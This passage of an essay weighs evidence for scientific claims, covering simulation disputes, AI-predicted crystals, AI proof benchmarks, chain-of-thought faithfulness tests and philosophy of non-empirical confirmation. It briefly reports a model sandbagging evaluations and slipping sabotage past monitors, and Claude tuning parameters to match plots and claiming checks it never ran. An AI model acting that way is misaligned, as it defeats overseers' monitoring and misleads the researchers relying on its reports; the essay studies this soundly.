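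The nodes have clearly caused errors in other systems. Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*, studied two small hydrogen-bonded complexes for which diffusion Monte Carlo had given stronger binding than coupled cluster. For a pair of acetic acid molecules, they reproduced the earlier diffusion Monte Carlo result with ordinary nodes, getting 20.13 kcal/mol. A more flexible wavefunction moved the nodes and gave 19.65 ± 0.14, in agreement with their coupled cluster value of 19.52. Each improvement they tried to the coupled cluster calculations left the discrepancy about the same or slightly increased it.

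Better nodes may not resolve the disagreement for the large complexes, though. *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo* (Nakano, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found that optimising the nodes improved agreement for hydrogen-bonded systems but had a negligible effect where the attraction comes mostly from fluctuations in the electrons' positions. Such fluctuations hold the coronene pair together. The cause therefore seems settled for the hydrogen-bonded cases but is still open for the large, flat molecules that started the dispute.

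The original error bars were careful, but they covered only the sources of error that the researchers could vary and measure, such as the amount of sampling. They did not include the limits of the methods themselves. The researchers found the discrepancy only because they ran both methods.

### Stable, new, makeable and useful

Small energy differences also determine whether a predicted crystal counts as stable. The calculation compares the crystal with every combination of known substances that has the same overall composition. Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −0.45 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. The competing compounds A₃B and AB₃ are both at −0.40, so an equal mixture of them is too, and AB is stable by 0.05. If someone then finds a lower-energy arrangement of A₃B at −0.52, the mixture drops to −0.46 and AB is no longer stable, although its own energy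 hasn't changed.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system that proposes crystals, estimates their energies with a neural network and checks the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT). Amil Merchant and colleagues reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that GNoME had found 2.2 million structures more stable than the known competitors. About 380,000 remained stable when also compared with the other new structures.

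Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined DeepMind's list of predicted crystals in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were simple variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the crystals. Those syntheses support the energy calculations, but they don't show that the compounds are useful.

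A robotic laboratory at Berkeley, the A-Lab, tried to make predicted compounds. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues first reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes and interpreting the products' X-ray patterns. Josh Leeman and colleagues examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was a new material. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable and judged that about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random.

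The DFT calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own set of positions in the crystal. That arrangement often has the lowest energy, but heat favours disorder. If two elements share all the positions equally, the disorder lowers the free energy by about kT ln 2 per atom, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin this is 0.06 eV per atom, enough to outweigh an energy advantage of 0.05 eV per atom for the ordered crystal. A calculation that leaves this out can predict the wrong product even if its energies are accurate.

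Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. This is a fair defence of the robot as engineering, but the group needed the better analysis to support its claim to have made novel materials.

Both disputes involved claims of different kinds that news reports tended to run together.

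| Claim about a crystal | What supports it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable according to the calculation | No listed competitor has a lower energy | The functional is inaccurate, or the list lacks a competitor |
| New | A search of databases and older literature | It is an ordered version of a known disordered compound |
| Makeable | A sample whose structure specialists have confirmed | The X-ray pattern belongs to something else |
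| Useful | Measured properties and a realistic cost | The calculated property disappears in a real sample |

A material can be made even if it isn't stable. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

### Learned potentials and functionals

DFT is too slow to follow thousands of atoms for long. Researchers increasingly replace it with a machine-learned potential, a network that takes the positions of the atoms and returns the energy and forces without calculating how the electrons behave. Some recent potentials, such as Meta's UMA (2025), cover a wide range of molecules and materials. They are orders of magnitude faster than DFT and often nearly as accurate.

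Researchers check a machine-learned potential by comparing its predictions with density functional theory (DFT) calculations that they kept out of its training. A search for stable crystals is also a demanding test, because it selects the structures with the lowest predicted energies, including many whose energies the network has underestimated. Recalculating the selected structures with DFT, as the GNoME team did, catches these mistakes. Neither check detects errors in the functional used for the DFT calculations, which the potential inherits through its training data.

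Networks can also supply the uncertain term in DFT itself. In 2025 Microsoft researchers introduced Skala, a functional trained largely on accurate wavefunction calculations for small molecules. This is a promising way to reduce DFT's main weakness, and a learned functional can be tested against measured energies like any other. But errors in the reference calculations can pass into the functional, and then into any potential trained on its results. Schäfer and colleagues make the same point about training data in general. The reference methods still disagree with each other for large molecules.

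### Testing written claims by calculation

*PHYVER* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) connects these tools to check a sentence from a paper or patent. A language model extracts the material, the conditions and the claimed properties. Another network proposes a crystal structure, UMA adjusts the atoms to lower the energy, and a DFT program calculates properties. The language model then rates the claim on a five-point scale from false to true.

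On a set of 25 claims written and rated by experts, GPT-5.1 came within one point of the experts' rating 50% of the time when working from the text alone and 70% of the time with the calculations. The set is too small for much confidence in the difference. The scores apparently leave out some of the claims, since neither 50% nor 70% of 25 is a whole number.

The worked examples are less encouraging than the scores. In one, the claim is that an alloy of 80% zinc and 20% aluminium is solid at 870 kelvin and is a semiconductor with a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron) of about 0.3 eV. The system correctly rejected this, but partly because it had wrongly calculated a gap of 1.51 eV. The alloy is a metal and has no gap. The system had represented it by ten atoms, and a group that small can have a gap that the bulk metal lacks.

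Another claim is that phosphorus atoms squeezed between the atoms of a silicon crystal are unstable compared with phosphorus atoms that replace silicon. Testing it requires the energies of both arrangements, but the system calculated only the squeezed one. It found large leftover forces, a sign of instability, and counted them against the claim, although the claim predicts instability. The experts also labeled the claim "false", which is puzzling because phosphorus normally replaces silicon atoms in doped silicon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparative claims need a matching calculation for the alternative, and present the system as an aid to expert judgment and experiment, not a replacement for them.

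## Does it help to read the AI's reasoning or to ask a second AI?

When an AI system's claim has no certificate and no calculation can test it, people often turn to evidence about the system itself. They may read its written reasoning, look up how often it has been right before, or ask another AI system for a second opinion.

### Does the written reasoning show where the answer came from?

Recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this text reflects what determined the answer by planting a hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. They pick C at random from the options the model did not choose the first time. If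 the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports hint tests on reasoning models from several developers. A Claude Sonnet model classed 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, meaning that it acknowledged the hint's role. A second method, which combined a keyword search with another language model, gave 82.6%. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that invite the model to agree with someone's opinion. Automatic judges therefore disagree even about whether a text acknowledges using a hint, which is much easier to judge than whether a proof is right.

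The models mentioned the hint far less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Two other models mentioned it in about 98% of their chains of thought and in 3% and 5% of their answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. A reader who sees only a model's finished paper may learn very little about how the model reached its conclusions.

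*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Searching for words can also mislead when a model mentions a hint that didn't influence it. The criticism is fair, but the paper tested only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The newest models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack.

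OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These tests mostly concern a model told to hide something, and most scientific errors do not arise that way. They are more relevant to cases like Matthew Schwartz's project, in which Claude adjusted parameters to make its plots match.

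A reader who has a complete argument, though, doesn't need a faithful record of how the model arrived at it. The proof of the gluon formula would be just as valid if the model had found the formula some other way and written the proof afterwards. A faithful record also wouldn't make a bad argument any better.

A faithful record matters when the claim depends on what happened during the work, such as how many times a simulation ran or whether anyone changed the settings after seeing the result. Claude told Schwartz that it had verified things it had not checked. The best evidence in such cases is a log kept by the software that ran the calculation, since the model does not write that log.

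### Can scientists ignore where an idea came from?

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that a neural network's opacity often doesn't matter, because scientists can treat its output as a suggestion and justify the resulting claim by other means. Philosophers call the stage where an idea arises the context of discovery, and the stage where it is justified the context of justification.

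One of his examples is a 2021 study of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three measurements that affected the prediction most and used them to formulate a conjecture. The network's accuracy gave them a reason to look for a proof but wasn't part of the justification for the result, so it didn't matter that nobody could state the network's rule. The gluon formula fits this pattern too, since GPT-5.2 Pro guessed it before anyone had a proof.

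Duede accepts that opacity is an obstacle when the network's output is itself the finding, as in the prediction of protein structures. The main support for such a finding is the network's success on test data, which he thinks falls short of the standard in most disciplines. The same applies to a network that estimates the amount of matter in the universe from a map of the sky. Cosmologists do use such estimates after testing the network's coverage, so his standard may be stricter than theirs, but those tests assume that the simulator is right.

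Also, opacity in discovery is harmless only if the later check is strong, so Duede's argument helps least with the claims that are hardest to test. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 conjectures, of which 10 are right, and a check passes all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 99 wrong conjectures pass along with the 10 right ones, and only about 9% of those that pass are right. A proof checker would stop nearly all of the 99. But a theory about energies that experiments can't reach can mostly be checked only for internal consistency and agreement with known limits, and many wrong theories can pass those checks.

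### How often has the system been right?

That calculation depends heavily on the share of a system's claims that are right before any check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) goes through the year's main results, but a list of successes can't supply this share because it leaves out the failures. The First Proof project gives a better estimate because its organisers choose the problems in advance. Each round has ten research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so a system can't look up the answers.

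In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) held an informal first round. In *First Proof*, they posted ten questions and kept the answers encrypted while anyone could try to solve them. AI systems together solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI thought five or six of its own proofs were probably correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct.

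The organisers ran the June round themselves and gave the systems no human help. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check its work. Thirty specialists graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee was confident that another specialist could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best system got "six or seven" basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

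The referees noticed that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and skim over the hardest ones. Some said a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. Careful detail in most of a proof was therefore a poor guide to whether the proof was right, and a reader with little time would do better to start with the hardest step.

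For the October round, the organisers gave wrong answers negative scores, so that a system would score higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The table combines the models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) with the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

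| System | Models it uses | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose internals are public | 0 |

Siege declined five problems, which saved it from possible penalties, but the referees counted only three of the five answers it chose to submit as correct.

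The improvement since February is large, but ten problems are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. That range does not account for ProofCouncil being the best of five systems.

### What does a second AI add?

Suppose a checker reviews 100 right claims and 100 wrong ones. It passes every right claim and one in ten of the wrong ones, so 110 claims pass, and 91% of them are right. If a second checker with the same error rate makes its mistakes independently, it passes only one of the 10 remaining wrong claims, and the share that is right rises to 99%. If the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 10, and the share stays at 91%.

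The result also depends on how many claims were right at the start:

| Right before any check | After one pass | After two independent passes | After two passes with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 71% | 96% | 71% |
| 5 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 91% |
| 7 in 10 | 96% | 99.6% | 96% |

The public models' record in February was two in ten, and GPT-6 Astra's in October was seven in ten. With a checker this good, a claim from Astra that passed one check would be as likely to be correct as a claim from the earlier models that passed two independent checks.

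Real checkers probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose three of the 100 wrong claims contain an error that no current model recognises. Those three will pass no matter how many models check them, so with even odds at the start, the probability that a claim that passes is correct cannot exceed 100/103, or about 97%.

Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that AI and human proofs cite. In these citations, proofs from different AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs, and the pattern held across models. The comparison did not measure how often the proofs' errors coincide, but systems that rely on the same earlier results may well overlook the same alternatives.

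In the June round of First Proof, ProofCouncil and a harness from UCLA, which both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, missed the same connection on one problem. The problem asked when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones is likely enough to reach its average. The main insight in the original solution was a connection with a conjecture from almost 40 years ago, on which other mathematicians had already made progress. ProofCouncil still produced correct partial results, while the UCLA harness based its proof on a false lemma. In physics, models from different companies have missed the same errors, both in Schwartz's calculation and, if Jonathan Oppenheim is right, in Steve Hsu's paper. These cases show that AI systems can share mistakes, but they are too few to estimate how often.

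Using models from several companies may help. ProofCouncil did so in October and solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. However, it also used a Pro version of Astra and spent $1,888 on computing, compared with $36 for Astra alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the other companies' models helped. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved fewer problems than Astra alone.

There is little direct evidence on how well models judge research-level proofs. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 chemistry project in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones, but that model is long out of date. In the June round, the UCLA harness accepted its own false lemma, which it attributed to papers that don't appear to contain it. The referees rejected the proof and constructed a counterexample. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical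 Discovery* used a second language model to grade answers to the October problems by comparing them with the published solutions, which is much easier than reviewing a new claim. The paper says these grades are not proof reviews.

An AI reviewer's objection is usually more useful than its approval, because an objection gives a person something specific to check. When an AI reviewer flagged that a set of Michael Douglas's axioms lacked necessary conditions, he could check the axioms himself. A counterexample is better still, because once checked it proves the claim false. Asking a second model for the weakest step in an argument, or for a case where the conclusion fails, is therefore better than just asking whether the argument is correct.

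### Problems whose answers nobody can look up

First Proof's referees could read each proof and compare it with a known solution. Nobody can compile a similar record of right and wrong answers for theories of quantum gravity, because nobody finds out which theories were right. An AI checker's error rate can't be measured there either, because learning that a model passes one wrong claim in ten requires knowing which claims are wrong.

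A system's record on checkable problems may also depend heavily on the check itself. In August an AI-assisted search produced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can test a candidate almost instantly, so a search can discard any number of failed candidates until it finds one that works.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model behind OpenAI's October release claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. If the model reported failure on the others, it is good at recognising when it can't solve a problem. If it produced thousands of faulty proofs that some check then rejected, it would be much less reliable on questions where no such check exists. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems, so outsiders can't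 tell which happened.

Systems in the June round did best when a problem resembled published work. On one problem, three of the four systems adapted a proof about paper Möbius bands that the geometer Richard Schwartz had published the year before. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry whose solution needed a new way to tell two similar questions apart. Claims that nobody can test are often further from established results than either of these problems.

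Experts had also already stated the assumptions in the First Proof problems. Someone who proposes a new physical theory has to choose the assumptions, and First Proof doesn't measure that ability. A good record is evidence that a system's conclusions follow from its premises, because that is what the referees tested, but it is much weaker evidence that the premises describe nature.

### Can anyone refute the claim that an AI made a discovery?

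Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many reports of AI discoveries are not scientific claims by Karl Popper's standard, because nobody could show them to be false. He objects to the claim that an AI system reasoned its way to a theorem or formula, not to the theorem or formula itself.

Developers usually keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check whether the answer was already in them, perhaps in another language. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may not be able to repeat the experiment. Without the full conversation, readers can't tell how much the scientists contributed. Reports also tend to leave out failed attempts, and they don't show what the same people could have done without AI.

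Mossel therefore asks developers to publish the training method, the training data with a tool for searching it, the trained model and the complete transcript. If a report claims that AI made researchers more productive, he also wants it to list who worked on the project, how much effort they put in and what resources they used.

He is right about the missing records, but "not refutable" is too strong. The referees in June had no access to training data, yet they could tell that the three solutions to the Möbius problem were not original. Two of the solutions reused the labels T, B, D and H from Schwartz's paper without citing it. However, one of the referees was evidently Schwartz. Where nobody recognises the source, a borrowed argument could pass as a discovery, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence of originality.

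First Proof meets several of Mossel's demands. Its organisers publish the problems, solutions, code, logs and costs, including those of failed attempts. They can't publish the training data or internals of commercial models, but using unpublished problems partly makes up for this, because the exact solutions are unlikely to be in the data. Of the October systems, Humanize came closest to Mossel's standard because its model is public, but it solved none of the problems. Applying his rules strictly would exclude the systems whose abilities people most want to assess.

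OpenAI's October release is much further from the standard. It includes the prompts for only ten proofs, and Leech and colleagues object that what OpenAI calls "reasoning traces" are compressed summaries. These gaps affect only who or what deserves the credit when a theorem has a sound Lean proof, but they also affect whether to believe a claim that has no certificate. For example, a formula that matches three known limits on the first attempt is better supported than one that a system selected from a thousand candidates because it matched them.

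## Can a theory be supported without any test of its own?

A theory of quantum gravity can agree with everything physicists have measured and still make no new prediction that anyone can check. Many physicists nevertheless spend decades on such theories and believe they have good reasons to trust them. Whether those reasons count as evidence has been in dispute for more than ten years.

In string theory, the best-known example, every particle is a tiny vibrating string in a space with extra dimensions. Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, explain that these dimensions are curled up too tightly for any practicable collider to detect. The theory also relies on supersymmetry, which gives each known particle an unseen partner. Physicists at the LHC have looked for these partners without success, but they may be too heavy for the LHC to produce.

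The multiverse is even harder to test, because nobody can observe universes other than our own. Some constants of nature have values within the small range that allows life, and one of them, the cosmological constant, is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than quantum field theory suggests. If there are countless universes with different constants, at least one will suit life, and anyone who measures the constants must live in a universe that does.

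### Dawid's three arguments

The philosopher Richard Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that a theory can gain support from observations it doesn't predict. He has three kinds in mind:

1. Scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have found none.
2. The theory turns out to explain things that it was not designed to explain.
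3. Similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests.

All three observations are indirect evidence that few theories could fit the existing data and still disagree about future measurements. If there are very few, a search for alternatives will probably fail. Each theory will also tend to solve several problems, because there are more problems than theories to solve them. And the theories that scientists settle on will often turn out to be right, because there are few wrong ones to choose. Scarcity therefore makes it more likely that the theory physicists have is right.

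Dawid accepts that each argument is weak by itself. An unsuccessful search for alternatives may only mean that the searchers weren't clever enough. A theory may explain two things because they share a cause unrelated to the theory. And the success of older theories is little evidence for a new one unless the new one resembles them. But the arguments can support each other. For example, if theories without known alternatives have usually passed their tests, the scientists who looked for alternatives were probably competent. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), which discusses the idea that the early universe expanded extremely fast, stresses that at least two of the arguments have to apply together.

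The Higgs boson is his strongest example. Most particle physicists were confident of the general mechanism behind it long before experimenters found the particle in 2012, partly because nobody had found another way to account for the data. They were not confident of any detailed version of the mechanism, and some of the details are still open.

Dawid doesn't count a theory's elegance or a physicist's gut feeling as support, because nobody can measure them reliably and no observation connects them with success. He also avoids claiming that an untested theory is probably true. He calls a theory viable if it agrees with every observation people could make within some range, such as collisions up to a given energy. His arguments might therefore support a multiverse theory's predictions about our own universe, but it is hard to see how they could support the existence of universes nobody can observe.

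### How much is an unsuccessful search worth?

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that failing to find an alternative raises the probability that a theory agrees with all past and future observations. A genuine alternative has to meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the same data and predict something different. Changing the value of one parameter isn't enough. The proof makes five assumptions:

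1. The result of the search is relevant to the theory only because of what it suggests about the number of alternatives.
2. The number of alternatives doesn't depend on how hard they are to find.
3. Extra alternatives never make an unsuccessful search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both an unsuccessful search and the theory's success more likely.

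The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain. But it guarantees only that the probability rises, and the rise could be tiny.

Some invented numbers illustrate what the size depends on. Suppose rivals are as likely to exist as not, and the theory is right with probability 0.9 if there are none and 0.1 if there are some. The theory's probability is then 0.50 before the search. If there are no rivals, the search comes up empty with probability 0.9, because the searchers sometimes mistake a faulty theory for a rival. If there are rivals, it comes up empty with probability 0.5. An empty search then has an overall probability of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and it raises the probability that there are no rivals to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. The theory's new probability is

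0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.1 ≈ 0.61

A more thorough search makes a large difference, and so does the starting point:

| Chance of rivals before the search | Theory before the search | After an empty search that misses half of real rivals | After an empty search that misses one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The philosopher Tushar Menon argues that the support is substantial only if people choose implausible starting probabilities. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful field. His reply seems right for particle physics in the decades before the Higgs discovery, when experiments kept confirming the theory. It is less clearly right for quantum gravity, where no theory has passed a test of its own.

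An empty search also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for the searchers. Suppose they are equally likely to be competent, missing one real rival in ten, or to find the problem too hard, missing nine in ten. On average they miss half, so an empty search again raises the theory's probability from 0.50 to 0.61. But it raises the probability that the problem is too hard for them from 0.50 to 0.64. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that an empty search may support this explanation more than it supports the theory, so they also rely on the field's past successes.

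Other philosophers have questioned the proof itself. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled out the second assumption and proved a more general version of the theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof begs the question and cannot persuade an empiricist who didn't already accept this kind of support. The assumptions look mild enough to persuade many people that failing to find alternatives gives a theory some support. How much support depends on the searchers' competence, which the theorem can't establish.

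### Could AI make the search more thorough?

Dawid and colleagues list computing power and mathematical resources among the factors that affect whether a search for rival theories succeeds. They did not apply their model to AI, but it implies that if an AI system missed fewer rivals, its failure to find any could be much stronger evidence for the existing theory. The rest of this argument is an inference from their model, not an experimental finding.

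To use an AI search in this way, physicists would need to know how often the system misses a rival theory that exists. They could test it on problems with several known solutions, but its training data may include those solutions. The rivals that matter most are the ones nobody has thought of, which may be much harder for it to find, as the June round of First Proof suggests.

Running the system many times would help little if every run missed the same rival theories, just as a second AI checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. A model trained on string theorists' papers could easily reproduce their assumptions about what a theory of quantum gravity must look like.

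An AI search might also find rivals, which would count against the theory. In the example above, the theory's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.18 if the AI reports a rival and its search misses only one rival in ten. The probability falls further, to 0.10, if physicists confirm that the rival is genuine.

That confirmation could be slow. Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity, for example, may not describe a consistent theory, and physicists can't count a proposal as an alternative until they settle questions like that. AI systems may therefore produce proposals faster than people can judge them, leaving the number of real alternatives as uncertain as before.

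Having more rival theories need not be bad for physics. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that competition between theories, together with unexpected explanations, gives a theory stronger support than a lack of alternatives does. It also points out that cautious physicists usually claim only that their theory is the best available.

Unexpected explanations could be weaker support for a theory, however, if an AI system tries many theories and keeps the one that happens to provide them. The argument from past success may also apply less well to AI-generated theories, because the past successes came from people working in a different way.

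### The objections of Ellis, Silk and Rovelli

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk believe physicists who rely on arguments like these are "moving the goalposts". They think a theory must be testable to be scientific, and its supporters should be able to say what evidence would make them abandon it. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* notes that this rule would disqualify most of the leading theories of the past 40 years.

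Ellis and Silk make a good case against the multiverse as an explanation of the physical constants. If every combination of values occurs somewhere, its supporters could give the same explanation whatever astronomers measured. Astronomers could refute one of the more definite versions by finding that space curves in a particular way, but the other versions would survive. Their argument is less decisive against string theory, which has consequences that experiments could test in principle.

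They also point out that nobody can know that a theory has no alternatives, which is true but doesn't refute an argument about probabilities. They have a better reply to the claim that only string theory can unify gravity with the other forces. Gravity is an effect of curved spacetime, so it may not need to be unified with them. In that case, physicists have been trying to solve the wrong problem, and finding only one solution to it is no evidence that the solution describes nature.

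Ellis and Silk list attractive theories that turned out to be wrong, including SU(5), an early attempt to unify three of the forces. The argument from past success has to include such failures, or the record will look better than it is.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, accepts that scientists have always used such arguments. Einstein, for example, trusted general relativity before astronomers saw the Sun bend starlight. But Rovelli separates this preliminary appraisal from the testing that makes a theory reliable, and thinks Dawid blurs the two by calling both "confirmation". Philosophers who follow Bayes' theorem say evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, whereas most physicists use the word only for very strong evidence.

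Rovelli also argues that every claim that a theory has no alternative depends on assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival approach he helped develop, call it the "only game in town" too, but under different assumptions. This is a serious problem for Dawid's first argument, because failing to find alternatives supports a theory only if the requirements that guided the search are right, and here physicists disagree about them.

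The third objection concerns evidence that already exists. According to Rovelli, string theorists predicted supersymmetric particles at low energies, black holes at CERN and a negative cosmological constant, and all three predictions failed. The theory is flexible enough to accommodate these failures, but each should still lower its probability, by an amount that depends on how firmly the theory made the prediction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the LHC had a 60% chance of finding supersymmetric particles if string theory was right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. Not finding them would lower the theory's probability from 0.61 to 0.48, and this drop is larger than the gain from the unsuccessful search for rivals.

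Dawid replies that he never meant such support to replace testing. He says it has never been conclusive in any field of science, and he doesn't expect it to become so in physics. He compares it to learning about an event from witnesses, where the best check is still to look for oneself. It also depends on tests elsewhere, because without them there would be no past successes to cite. He maintains only that the support can be significant, and that it would be a mistake to treat a theory that has it like one people know nothing about.

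This answers the charge that Dawid wants to abandon testing, but not Rovelli's points about string theory. Rovelli reports that the string theorist Joseph Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%, and nothing in Dawid's account justifies a figure that high.

### Can a fluid stand in for a black hole?

Some physicists have tried experimenting on something similar when they couldn't test a theory directly. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off a faint glow, but the glow from any known black hole would be far too weak to detect. In 1981 William Unruh suggested looking for the same effect in a moving fluid, using sound in place of light.

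One can picture a black hole as space flowing inwards like a river, at a speed that depends on the distance r from the centre:

v = √(2GM/r)

Here M is the black hole's mass and G is Newton's gravitational constant. Light can't escape from inside the radius where v reaches the speed of light. If a fluid flows in a suitable way, the equation for sound in it has the same form as the equation for a simple field around a black hole. Sound can't escape from the region where the fluid moves faster than sound, so physicists call these systems "dumb holes".

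*Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, 2017) describes why the experiment is hard. Water flowing through a nozzle with a radius of a millimetre would emit thermal sound at about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, which nobody could detect in water at room temperature. One group instead sent surface waves against water flowing over an obstacle and found a pattern that matched Hawking's calculation, but only for the non-quantum version of the effect. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum version in a gas close to absolute zero. He measured correlations between pairs of sound particles on opposite sides of the horizon, which nobody could do with a real black hole.

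The experiments are relevant to a known weakness in Hawking's calculation. If one traces the radiation back towards the horizon, its wavelength becomes so short that the theory he used should no longer apply. The theory of fluids has a similar problem, because a fluid isn't continuous at the scale of atoms. But physicists understand atoms, so they can find out whether the theory's failure at that scale spoils the effect. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated in 2005 that the effect doesn't depend on short-distance details if certain conditions hold.

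Dardashti and colleagues argue that experiments on fluids, light and cold gases could support this calculation. These systems differ from one another at short distances, so if the effect appeared in all of them, it would probably not depend on short-distance physics in black holes either. The experiments could then confirm Hawking radiation. They do not claim this has happened yet, because they think too narrow a range of systems has been tested.

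Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument is circular. The experiments can show that anything Hawking's model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes real black holes, which is partly what physicists wanted to find out by detecting the radiation. The 2005 calculation also assumes that relativity fails in a particular way at very short distances, which ordinary experiments suggest is unlikely.

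Suppose Hawking radiation depends on two independent conditions: short-distance physics must not destroy it (probability 0.5), and Hawking's model must be right about black holes in other respects (probability 0.6). The probability of the radiation is then 0.3. If experiments on fluids made the first condition certain, it would rise to 0.6, but more of them could not raise it further. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti, Stephan Hartmann and colleagues likewise find that the support levels off and that even a very wide range of experiments would not be conclusive.

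Crowther and colleagues would reject even the rise to 0.6, because it assumes that black holes and fluids belong to the same class. They complain that by this reasoning, physicists could become ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". They still think the experiments are useful for exploring the model and studying the fluids.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, take a position between the two. They agree that success in many different systems adds little by itself, but they think a fluid can be similar enough to a black hole in the relevant respects to provide limited evidence about the short-distance problem. In their view, Crowther and colleagues' standard would also have ruled out Galileo's argument that the Moon has mountains. He relied on a comparison with shadows on Earth and had to assume that light behaves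 the same way on the Moon.

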